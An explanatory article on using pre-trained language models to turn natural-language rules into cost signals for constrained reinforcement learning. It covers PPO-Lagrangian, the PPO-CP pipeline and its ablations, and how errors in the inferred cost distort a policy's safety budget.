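# Inferring constraint costs from pre-trained language models for safe reinforcement learning

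## What is a constraint cost, and why infer it from language?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Training is divided into episodes, each of which starts afresh and ends when the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode.

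Rewarding an agent for its task does not by itself keep the agent within rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even if the television is on the best route for cleaning the house. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which is above zero at steps where the agent breaks a rule and zero at all others. People usually program a separate cost function for each rule in each environment, and papers call its output the ground-truth cost. "Hand-written cost" is more exact, because the function covers only what its programmers thought of. An inferred cost comes from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a very large body of text. The model takes the rule in ordinary language and a record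 of the agent's behaviour as input, and its output replaces that of the hand-written function.

### Reward under a budget

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma, C \rangle$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $R$ is the reward function, $C$ is the cost function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. The agent has to solve

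$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le H .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces, and $H$ is the budget, the largest expected total cost allowed per episode.

Because the limit applies to an average, single episodes can exceed it. Without discounting, a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a budget of 25. Yang and colleagues also limit the average cost and leave stricter constraints, such as a ban on any violation, to future work.

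A fixed penalty for each violation is hard to choose, though subtracting one from the reward and running an ordinary algorithm would be simpler. Yang and colleagues warn that a large penalty can destabilise training and produce an agent that does not move. If the penalty is small, the agent can still gain more reward by violating the constraint.

### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during training. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. After each batch of episodes PPO estimates the advantage of every action the agent took, meaning how much better things went than the policy's average from that state, and it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It also clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy far on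 the strength of one batch. The Lagrangian version estimates a second advantage, for cost, and maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\, J_C(\pi),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. After each round the algorithm corrects the price. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write the correction as follows, with $H$ here in place of their symbol for the budget:

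$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-H)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero.

Take a budget of 25, a step size of 0.02 and a multiplier that starts at 0.5. Suppose that a shortcut across forbidden ground gains the agent 6 extra reward per episode and adds 10 to the cost. At the starting multiplier the shortcut is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, so training favours it. Three rounds with measured costs of 40, 20 and 10 then go like this:

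| Round | Measured cost | Change in multiplier | New multiplier | Worth of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.02 × (40 − 25) = +0.30 | 0.80 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.02 × (20 − 25) = −0.10 | 0.70 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.02 × (10 − 25) = −0.30 | 0.40 | 6 − 4 = +2 |

After the first round, the shortcut is no longer worth taking. By the end of the third, the multiplier has dropped so far that the shortcut is worth taking again, and cost will probably climb. Belouadah and colleagues treat this swing as a well-known weakness of the whole family of algorithms. The multiplier changes only after the cost does, so the policy is unsafe while the multiplier is still small and too cautious once it is large.

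The measured cost in such a run is often the number of violations. Lou and colleagues compare the budget with the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode, so if each violation has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode.

These calculations use only the costs $c_t$, not the rule itself. Lou and colleagues could therefore keep PPO-Lagrangian's default settings and replace the hand-written costs with inferred ones. For the same reason, a wrong cost affects the multiplier and the policy just as a correct one would.

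### Writing the cost by hand

In a small simulator a cost function can be very short. For "do not step on lava" it returns 1 if the agent's tile is lava and 0 otherwise. Slightly harder rules already take some thought. Yang and colleagues start from the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" and give a formal version, which amounts to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t\in\text{lava}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no earlier } s_{t'}\in\text{water}]=0 .$$

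The first factor is 1 when the agent stands on lava at step $t$. The second is 1 if the agent has not yet stood on water. Their product is therefore 1 only when the agent stands on lava before it has stood on water, which the rule forbids at every step of the episode. Many people who could state this rule in a sentence could not write the formula, and a different rule would need a new formula.

Lou and colleagues stress that writing a cost function can require knowledge of the environment that better programming would not supply. If a robot must keep away from objects that could damage it, the programmer has to know and list every such object in the environment beforehand. If the list omits one, the function assigns no cost to hitting it, so the constraint does not train the robot to avoid it.

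Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues had made a similar complaint about reward functions in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (2020). Writing them often takes specialist skill and quickly becomes hard to scale as tasks grow more complex, and each new task may need a new function. But people find it relatively easy to say in words what an agent should or should not do.

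The labour saved is partly hypothetical in the experiments that follow. Researchers test inferred costs mostly in simulators that already have a hand-written cost, which took little effort to write, because they need it to check the inferred one. The argument that inference saves labour applies to settings without a hand-written cost, where researchers can't make this comparison.

### A sentence in place of a function

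Lou and colleagues replace the cost function $C$ in the tuple with a set $X$ of sentences and a mapping $M$ that assigns each sentence $x$ a cost function $C^{x}$. This function returns 1 if an action in a given state breaks the rule stated in $x$ and 0 otherwise. One sentence is drawn at the start of each episode and applies until the end. The agent receives the sentence but never the value of $C^{x}$.

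$M$ thus represents how a competent reader would interpret the sentence, and in practice it has to be approximated. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) applies the same mapping to agents that produce text, with "Do not reveal private data" as an example. A programmer would struggle to write a function for that rule because no variable in the environment records whether a phrase is private.

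Ordinary rules also contain information that this formulation does not capture. One sentence in Yang and colleagues' dataset allows the agent to walk on lava "but only up to 5 times", which sets a budget as well as a forbidden tile. Yang and colleagues therefore derive the budget from the text, while Lou and colleagues set $H$ themselves as a training parameter. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". A function of one state and one action cannot represent this rule unless the state records that the agent has walked on grass.

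### Two methods from before pre-trained models

At a workshop on AI safety in February 2020, Prakash and colleagues presented a method based on a network they call a constraint checker. They wrote rules in structured language, meaning sentences of a fixed form such as "don't use red door". A person labelled whether each trajectory segment broke the rule paired with it. Prakash and colleagues trained the checker on these labels and used its output to provide an additional reward while the agent learned in Mini-Grid, a family of small grid worlds. They report that the agent solved its tasks within the constraints and could transfer the skill to other tasks.

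Yang and colleagues object that the method turns a constraint back into a negative reward, which mixes the task with the rule and gives up the algorithms that enforce a budget. Lou and colleagues object that the checker learns from labels that already record where the violations are, and in many tasks nobody has such labels. A person who labels segments doesn't have to write a function, but has to judge the segments by hand, and would presumably have to do it again for a new kind of rule.

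Yang and colleagues split their agent, POLCO, into a constraint interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the rule with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network that reads text word by word. It combines the result with the agent's view of the grid to produce a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks the cells the rule forbids. A second LSTM reads the rule and predicts the budget. For rules about the order of events, a further LSTM stores which states the agent has visited. The policy network receives the mask, the predicted budget and a running count of how far the agent has exceeded that budget.

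Yang and colleagues trained their system in two stages. First, they used data from an agent acting at random to train the interpreter to predict the true mask and budget for each observation and sentence. Then they froze the interpreter and trained the policy on the costs it predicted. Lou and colleagues say this method needs no ground-truth cost, but that is true only of the second stage. The labels in the first stage came from the hand-written cost specification, and Yang and colleagues name training without such labels as future work.

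Yang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote 984 constraint texts for the grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. They used about 80% of the texts for training and tested the agent on the rest, with new maps and, in the main experiment, a new reward function. The agent exceeded its budget by less than a comparison network that processed text and observations together without an interpreter. At best, the agent earned 11 times the reward of existing approaches and cut violations by a factor of 1.8, though they add that the absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

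These results partly conflict with a claim by Lou and colleagues that the interpreter cannot handle free-form or new constraints because it learned from labelled examples. The 197 grid-world texts in the test set were free-form and new, and the agent handled them better than competing agents did. However, each text reworded a constraint on lava, water or grass that the interpreter had already seen in training. The interpreter had no label for any other hazard, and the test did not include wording much stranger than the crowd workers'. The weakness is therefore plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not measure it.

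### What a pre-trained model brings

Pre-training exposes a language model to most everyday words in many contexts, so the model needs few or no labelled violations to relate "molten rock" to "lava". An encoder model, such as BERT, turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It should produce similar embeddings for "stay off the lava" and "never touch molten rock". A generative model, such as GPT, continues a text. Given a rambling story about burnt shoes and a request to state the rule, it can answer "avoid lava". Lou and colleagues used one model of each type in what they believe was the first application of pre-trained language models to safe reinforcement learning.

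Cosine similarity puts a number on how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two embeddings by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions and ranges from −1 to 1. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers.

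### Hazard-World-Grid and SafetyGoal

Two simulated environments recur in this literature. Yang and colleagues built the first, Hazard-World-Grid, on an existing grid-world package. The grid is 13 by 13 cells, including its walls. The agent can move in four directions and sees a 7 by 7 patch around itself. It earns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for a ball, a box and a key. Lava, water and grass are the hazards, and stepping on one that the current rule forbids incurs a cost of 1. The original rules are of three kinds: limits on how often the agent may enter a hazard, minimum distances it must keep from hazards, and bans that begin only after an earlier event.

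Lou and colleagues use a version with narrower rules and looser wording. Each of its 20 constraints is an instruction to avoid one kind of hazard, often phrased indirectly. An episode ends after 300 steps or once the agent has found all three objects. An object's value falls over the episode to a tenth of its original value, which rewards speed. In the *random* layout, the hazards are scattered. In *longpath*, lava fills the grid except for one winding safe path, so the layout is demanding when the rule forbids lava, but otherwise the agent can walk anywhere.

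SafetyGoal comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In each 1,000-step episode, the agent steers a robot across a flat plane to a goal, which moves each time the robot reaches it. The plane contains poisonous, burning, radioactive and biological hazards, and a sentence at the start of the episode indicates, more or less directly, which type to avoid. Lou and colleagues again use 20 constraints. Their easy, medium and hard levels contain two, four and six objects of each type, or 8, 16 and 24 in all.

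In both environments, Lou and colleagues use a text descriptor, a program that fills in sentence templates from the agent's observations, so no model has to recognise a hazard in a photograph. Their experiments therefore test how well a model matches one sentence to another, and hardly test perception. They ran each method only four times per task.

### Counting the errors

Researchers can score an inferred cost against a hand-written one, where one exists. For example, in an episode of 1,000 steps with 50 real violations, a model might flag 60 steps, 45 of them correctly and 15 as false alarms.

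- Recall is the share of real violations that the model flags: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged steps that are real violations: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless steps that the model wrongly flags: 15 of 950, or about 1.6%.

The last two figures describe the same 15 false alarms. The false-positive rate looks small because there are so many harmless steps, but a quarter of the model's flags are wrong. Missed violations and false alarms also partly cancel in the total, so PPO-Lagrangian would receive a cost of 60 for this episode when the true cost was 50.

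On the *random* layout of Hazard-World-Grid, Lou and colleagues report a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 98.0% for their full method, so about one in ten of its flags was false and it missed one violation in fifty. These two figures don't determine the false-positive rate, which also depends on how often the agent broke the rule. The rate would be about 1.2% if one step in ten was a violation, and about 11% if half were.

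## How can a language model turn a written rule into a cost?

Lou and colleagues obtained those two figures with PPO-CP (cost prediction), which changes only the source of the cost in PPO-Lagrangian. A generative model rewrites the rule as a short sentence, a program describes the agent's latest step in words, and an encoder turns both sentences into embeddings. The step gets a cost of 1 if the two embeddings are similar enough and 0 otherwise.

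### From a sentence to a zero or a one

GPT-3.5, a generative model from OpenAI, first condenses the rule, because rules written in free-form language can be long-winded or vague and may hint at a hazard without naming it. The condensed rule must forbid the same thing or behaviour as the original but can drop everything else. Lou and colleagues argue that GPT can remove ambiguity because it aligns with human values. That is an odd reason, since the step needs only an accurate paraphrase.

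The agent's observations are numbers, such as the codes of nearby tiles, which a sentence encoder can't usefully process. The text descriptor therefore uses templates to turn each observation, together with the agent's action, into a sentence. Lou and colleagues mention captioning models, which describe images in words, as an alternative.

Both sentences then go through all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small encoder from the Sentence-BERT family. With $h_c$ for the embedding of the condensed rule and $h_o$ for that of the observation, the inferred cost is

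$$\hat{c}_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula is based on the idea that a rule mentions what the agent must not do, so an observation that resembles the rule probably describes the agent doing it. The threshold $T$ is 0.4 in Hazard-World-Grid and 0.55 in SafetyGoal. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Lou and colleagues set it before training, and in the main text they give no procedure for finding a good value.

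In this invented example, a user writes, "The last robot I sent over that glowing orange rock lost its wheels. Please don't let that happen again." GPT-3.5 might condense this to "Do not walk on lava." When the agent moves onto a lava tile, the descriptor outputs "The agent is walking on lava." A few steps later, it outputs "The agent is walking on grass." If the similarities of these descriptions to the rule are 0.74 and 0.21 and the threshold is 0.4, the lava step gets a cost of 1 and the grass step gets a cost of 0. If the rule in the next episode forbids grass instead, the same two observations should get the opposite costs without any new code.

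### Tuning the encoder

"Do not walk on lava" and "Do not walk on water" share all their words but one. A general-purpose encoder may therefore place them close together, although they forbid different things. Lou and colleagues tune the encoder on pairs of condensed rules with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for separating some pairs and joining others:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\Big(Y_i-\cos(h^{i}_{1},h^{i}_{2})\Big)^2 .$$

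Here $h^i_1$ and $h^i_2$ are the embeddings of the two rules in pair $i$. The target $Y_i$ is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing or behaviour, and 0 otherwise. For example, a lava rule and a water rule have a target of 0. If their similarity is 0.6, they add ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 to the sum, and training pushes their embeddings apart. Two lava rules with a similarity of 0.7 are 0.3 below their target of 1, so they add ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. Training pulls them together half as strongly, because the strength is proportional to the gap between similarity and target.

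The tuning ran for only 10 iterations of 128 random pairs. Lou and colleagues then compared the inferred costs with the hand-written ones on the *random* layout of the grid world. The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
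| Without tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

Tuning cut the share of missed violations from 13.4% to 2.0%, while the share of false flags fell only from 12.6% to 10.2%. It's a little surprising that recall improved so much, because the loss compares rules only with other rules, not with observations. The hazard's name probably comes to dominate the embedding, since condensed rules differ in little else, and this also helps match a rule to an observation that contains the same name.

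Part of the gain from tuning may come from the choice of threshold. Tuning shifts the overall scale of the similarity scores, and Lou and colleagues give only one threshold, 0.4, for the grid world. If they used it for both encoders, the untuned one may have missed violations that a lower threshold would have caught.

The table also pools the results for all the rules. If 20 rules had equally many violations and the module missed every violation of one rule, recall could be at most 95%. Recall was 98%, so the module can't have missed every violation of a rule that accounted for 5% of them. But the false flags could come mainly from two or three rules that GPT-3.5 condensed badly, and the agent would face those errors each time one of those rules came up.

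### Inferred costs in the training loop

At the start of each episode, the training program draws a rule, condenses it and embeds it. The policy network receives this embedding as an extra input at every step, so one network can follow all the rules. After the episode, the cost module labels each recorded step 0 or 1.

Two more networks learn to predict, from a given state, the remaining reward and the remaining inferred cost under the current rule. PPO-Lagrangian computes its two advantages from these predictions. The Lagrange multiplier is updated as usual, with the average number of flags per episode as the measured cost. If the budget is 5 and the average is 12 flags, the multiplier rises even if the true number of violations is 4, because the update does not use the hand-written cost.

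This design also runs the large model, GPT-3.5, at most once per episode instead of at every step. In a run of 10,000 episodes with up to 300 steps each, the small encoder would process up to three million observations, but GPT-3.5 would condense only 10,000 rules. If there are 20 different rules, a program could store their condensed versions and call GPT-3.5 only 20 times.

### Results in five settings

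Lou and colleagues tested PPO-CP on the two grid-world layouts and the three levels of SafetyGoal, with 20 rules per environment and four runs of each method per setting. They used plain PPO, which ignores the rules, as an unconstrained baseline. They gave the hand-written cost to PPO-Lagrangian and to constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which computes each update so that reward rises while cost stays within its limit. They ran CPO only in SafetyGoal because its inventors designed it for robot movement.

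The agents with hand-written costs also received the embedded rule as an input, so PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-CP differed only in their source of cost. In the learning curves, PPO-CP's policies became about as safe as those trained with hand-written costs. In some settings PPO-CP's policies were safer, possibly because false alarms made them more cautious.

On the *random* layout, PPO-CP and PPO-Lagrangian also earned more reward than plain PPO, even though constraints normally reduce reward. Lou and colleagues attribute this to speed, since an agent that finishes early has fewer steps in which to break the rule and finds the objects while they are worth more. Some of the drop in violations per episode may therefore come from shorter episodes rather than from avoiding the hazard. Counting violations per step would separate the two effects.

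The main results for SafetyGoal are curves of reward and cost, without precision or recall. All the accuracy figures and tests of the pipeline's parts come from the grid world, where the encoder only has to distinguish three hazards.

### Removing or replacing parts of the pipeline

Lou and colleagues tested whether condensing matters by removing GPT-3.5 on the *longpath* layout and giving the encoder the rules as people had written them. Reward stayed about the same, but violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode and the inferred costs became much less accurate.

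Lava is the only hazard on *longpath*, so all the violations must come from episodes with a lava rule, and the averages within those episodes are probably higher than these. If a third of episodes had a lava rule, they would average 9.6 violations with condensing and 20.4 without it. Condensing halves the violations either way, but 9.6 steps on lava per episode would be a poor record for an agent told to stay off it.

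Lou and colleagues next replaced the encoder with an LSTM, an older kind of network. They trained it on pairs of rules for 10 iterations, because a network with random starting weights can't distinguish one rule from another. Its cost predictions were very poor, and the agent's training collapsed. But the agent performed well when it received the hand-written cost and the LSTM only encoded the rule for the policy network.

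An embedding that guides a policy only has to differ from rule to rule, because the policy can learn from the costs what each rule forbids. But to produce the cost, the embedding of a rule has to be close to that of an observation that breaks the rule. The LSTM was trained only on pairs of rules, so it could not learn how descriptions of behaviour relate to them. The pre-trained encoder had learned this kind of relation from ordinary text. The experiment therefore shows the value of pre-training, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an LSTM with the same pre-training could produce the cost.

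A simpler design would not use embeddings. Lou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4 the rule and the observation sentence, asked whether the agent had broken the rule, and used the answers as costs on *longpath*. With GPT-3.5, the agent earned the lowest reward and had the highest cost of all the variants. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the agent gradually learned to earn high rewards, but the results were still worse than with the pipeline.

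Lou and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 15 January 2024, so they compared their pipeline with models from 2023. The comparison was also uneven, because the pipeline had an encoder tuned on rules and a threshold set for the environment, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had only a prompt. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that a better model or a better prompt could change the ranking.

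### What the text descriptor contributes

Lou and colleagues claim that their method needs no ground-truth cost at any stage of training or evaluation. For evaluation, they can only mean that the agent runs without one, because they needed the hand-written cost to compute precision, recall and the number of violations. The claim is literally true of training, since the agent never receives a value of the hand-written cost. But much of the knowledge that a programmer would put into a cost function still enters the pipeline in other ways.

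The text descriptor supplies most of the information needed to compute the cost. To produce "The agent is walking on lava", a program has to read the tile type from the simulator, and the person who wrote the template had to know that there is lava and what to call it. A hand-written cost for lava uses the same tile type and adds a single comparison. The encoder only has to determine whether the hazard in the sentence is the one that the rule forbids.

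In SafetyGoal the robot moves across a continuous plane, so a program can't use tile types to detect contact with a hazard. A template that reports contact needs a line of code that sets how close counts as contact. That distance determines when a violation begins, and the language models have no influence on it. The object names also help the models, since a rule about burns is easy to connect with a "burning" hazard.

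The targets $Y_i$ in the contrastive loss supply further knowledge, since a person or program must identify which rules forbid the same thing. In the grid world, this means sorting the rules under lava, water and grass. A table of rules and their hazards, together with the descriptor, would then give the cost without any encoder. The encoder would be useful for rules that are not in the table. But in the main text, Lou and colleagues don't describe holding back any rules from tuning, so their results don't show how well the encoder handles new ones.

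The evaluation also lacks a comparison with keyword search. GPT-3.5 could condense the rule as before, and a program could then check whether the forbidden hazard's name appears in the descriptor's sentence. With three kinds of tile, this search might do as well as the encoder or better, since one in ten of the encoder's flags was false. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 98% recall depends on similarity of meaning and how much on a shared word.

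The pipeline still saves some labour, because one descriptor works for every rule about the things it can describe, whereas hand-written costs need a function for each kind of rule. The saving is small in these experiments, where the 20 grid-world rules concern only three hazards and three short functions would cover them. It could be large with hundreds of rules about many kinds of object.

The person who writes the descriptor also doesn't need to know which objects are dangerous. This partly solves a problem that Lou and colleagues see in hand-written costs, which is that programmers can forget a hazard. Suppose a kitchen robot's descriptor can name a stove, and a user later writes a rule about burns. The encoder might connect the two even though no programmer thought of stoves as a hazard. But if the descriptor has no word for a stove, no rule can keep the robot away from it. A captioning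 model would remove the need for templates, but somebody would have to train it on captioned examples.

### Negation, permissions and near misses

The similarity of two sentence embeddings depends heavily on what the sentences are about. The pipeline relies on this to match the rule "Do not walk on lava" with an observation that violates it, "The agent is walking on lava". For these to come out as similar, the word "not" must make little difference to the rule's embedding, but there is a risk that it will also make little difference to an observation's embedding. The next table shows how this could go wrong for this rule, using similarity values invented for illustration.

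| Observation sentence | Correct cost | Similarity (invented) | Cost at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is walking on lava | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| The agent is walking on grass | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| The agent is next to lava | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| The agent is not walking on lava | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.7 would give the correct cost in all four rows, but the same threshold applies to every rule in the environment. If GPT-3.5 condensed another user's rule to "Keep off molten ground", a real violation might have a similarity of only 0.55, and the higher threshold would miss it.

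A descriptor can prevent the errors in the last two rows by never producing those sentences. If it reports only the tile under the agent, the encoder doesn't need to distinguish "on" from "next to". The programmer has already made that distinction in code, much as they would in a hand-written cost.

Rules that include permissions are a problem. "You may cross the lava, but keep off the grass" mentions two hazards and forbids one, so its embedding would probably resemble the embeddings of both lava and grass observations. Condensing the rule could solve this, since GPT-3.5 only has to keep the part about grass.

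Rules with exceptions are harder to handle. For example, suppose the rule is "Do not walk on lava unless you are carrying the key." If the condensed version drops the exception, the agent is penalized for steps that the rule allows. If the exception stays, an observation that mentions both lava and the key may be more similar to the rule than one that mentions only lava, even though the rule allows walking on lava with the key.

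Some of the rules that Yang and colleagues collected for the original grid world set a minimum distance from a hazard. Under such a rule, "Water is two cells away" might describe a violation and "Water is four cells away" a safe step, though the sentences differ by one word. Other rules depend on earlier events, so a description of one step can't show whether they were broken. Dong, Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection in *From Text to Trajectory* to costs that depend on a single state.

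Lou and colleagues report no separate results for negation, permissions or near misses. Each of their rules tells the agent to avoid one kind of hazard, so exceptions and distances don't arise. However, they suspect that the module flags some risky but harmless steps, comparable to walking along a cliff edge. If so, some of the false flags are near misses, but the researchers didn't count how many.

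### An extension to several agents

No independent group seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest follow-up is *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors, Ziyan Wang and Yali Du, with the original. Its method, SMALL, keeps the condensing step, the descriptor and the encoder, but computes a separate inferred cost for each agent in a team. Wang and colleagues concluded that similarity alone may not capture a rule well enough, so they multiply it by a yes-or-no answer from a generative model.

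They also changed the tuning. The encoder learns from triplets, each containing a rule, a second rule that forbids the same thing, and a third that is different or unrelated. The loss falls to zero once the first rule is closer to the second than to the third by a set margin. They built the triplets from a separate set of rules that the agents did not encounter in later training. This avoids one weakness of the original experiments, because the encoder could not memorize the agents' own rules.

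Wang and colleagues then removed parts of SMALL, one at a time, on an easy task where two simulated ant-shaped robots had to reach goals and avoid hazards. The cost here is the number of times the robots touched a hazard.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.62 ± 2.13 | 5.82 ± 4.24 |
| Without tuning of the encoder | 6.33 ± 3.42 | 10.45 ± 3.94 |
| Without condensing | 12.50 ± 2.50 | 10.75 ± 3.65 |
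| Without the descriptor | 7.89 ± 3.10 | 9.62 ± 4.01 |

Without condensing, the cost was almost twice as high and the reward changed little, the same pattern Lou and colleagues found on *longpath*. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the experiments used only three random seeds and the ranges around the costs overlap.

In SMALL, the environment already supplies observations as text, and the descriptor program filters out everything that doesn't concern relevant objects or obstacles. When Wang and colleagues gave the encoder the unfiltered text (the row without the descriptor), cost rose by about two thirds and reward fell by about a third. A person's decision about what belongs in the sentence seems to matter about as much as the condensing step. The hazard's name was presumably still in the unfiltered text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it were missing.

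Some rules in the appendix combine a permission with a prohibition, and similarity might fail on these. Wang and colleagues do not report a separate score for them, and they leave ambiguous and conflicting rules to future work.

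## What does a wrong cost do to the policy trained on it?

When PPO-Lagrangian compares inferred costs with the budget, a false alarm counts as much as a real violation, and a missed violation does not count at all. A policy whose inferred costs stay within the budget may therefore break the rule more often than the budget allows, or much less often.

### How errors shift the budget

Suppose that an episode has $N$ steps and that the agent breaks the rule on $J$ of them. The model has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. On average it flags $rJ$ of the violations and $f(N-J)$ of the harmless steps. If each flag costs 1, the expected inferred cost is

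$$rJ+f(N-J)=fN+(r-f)J .$$

Training requires this to be at most $H$. As long as $r$ exceeds $f$, the number of real violations can be anything up to

$$J\le\frac{H-fN}{r-f}.$$

The numerator is the budget left after subtracting the false alarms that even a perfectly obedient agent would cause. The denominator is how much one more violation raises the expected inferred cost. If $r$ were below $f$, a violation would lower the expected cost, and training would encourage it.

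The derivation ignores discounting, fixes the length of the episode and assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same for every policy. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $H = 25$, it gives these results:

| Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms with no violations | Real violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 20 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 30 | none: no policy meets the budget |

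A model that catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless steps still cuts the real budget by four fifths. One that misses half of the violations doubles it. False alarms have such a large effect because nearly all steps are harmless. Even if the model misses a tenth of the violations, a false-positive rate above about 0.26% makes the real budget stricter than 25.

In the last row, an agent that never breaks the rule still has an expected cost of 30, so the multiplier keeps rising. With the step size of 0.02 from the opening example, the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 per round, or 10 in a hundred rounds. As it rises, the policy gives up more and more reward to avoid flags that would occur however the agent behaved.

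Even a correct cost can make a policy fail if it is weighted too heavily. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents to fight simulated StarCraft battles, with a cost for each unit lost. They rescaled reward and cost so that the two counted equally at a penalty weight of 1. At that weight, a team of eight won 97% of its battles with an average cost of 1.75. At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. Their cost was 8, the maximum, because surviving units also count as a cost if enemies remain. These figures come from three runs per weight.

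In Hazard-World-Grid, unlike in SafetyGoal, agents can also reduce false alarms by finishing sooner. At a false-positive rate of 3%, a harmless episode averages nine false alarms if it lasts 300 steps and three if it lasts 100, so false alarms give agents an added incentive to finish quickly.

### Can false alarms explain unusually safe policies?

Lou and colleagues conjecture that some PPO-CP policies were unusually safe because risky but harmless steps were flagged. The formula supports a weaker version of this, in which false alarms reduce the number of violations the budget allows even if they occur at random rather than on risky steps.

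The size of the effect is uncertain. The precision and recall on the *random* layout imply that the module raised about 109 flags for every 100 real violations. If this ratio also held for the final policy, a budget of 25 would allow about 23 real violations, and that difference would be hard to detect with four runs.

But the false-positive rate may stay constant instead of the ratio. At a rate of about 1.2%, which corresponds to violations on one step in ten, a full episode of 300 steps has 3.7 false alarms. Under an assumed budget of 5, that leaves room for only 1.3 real violations. The effect could therefore range from negligible to large, depending on the budget and how often the agent was breaking the rule.

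Training PPO-Lagrangian on the hand-written cost, with random false alarms added at the module's rate, could separate the two explanations. If its policies became as safe as PPO-CP's, a tighter budget would be enough to explain the result. Otherwise, the location of the false alarms would matter, as Lou and colleagues suspect. They report no such test, and chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

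### Why precision falls as the agent improves

The share of flags that are correct depends on the policy as well as on the model:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rJ}{rJ+f(N-J)} .$$

In the next table, recall stays at 98% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and only the number of the agent's rule violations per 1,000 steps changes.

| Steps that are violations | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
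| 10% | 98 | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 9.99 | 9% |

Successful training makes violations rarer, so precision can fall sharply even if the language model doesn't change. A precision of 92% on trajectories from an agent that often violates constraints is no evidence that most flags will still be correct at the end of training. Researchers who report precision should also report how common violations were in the data, or the false-positive rate.

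If false alarms fall at random on harmless steps, the agent doesn't learn to avoid anything in particular. But the false alarms use up the budget and add noise to the cost estimates, so the algorithm needs more episodes to learn which actions cause violations.

### When errors depend on behaviour

In practice, cost errors are rarely random. A language model that assigns the wrong cost to a situation once will probably do so every time, and training the policy changes how often that situation comes up.

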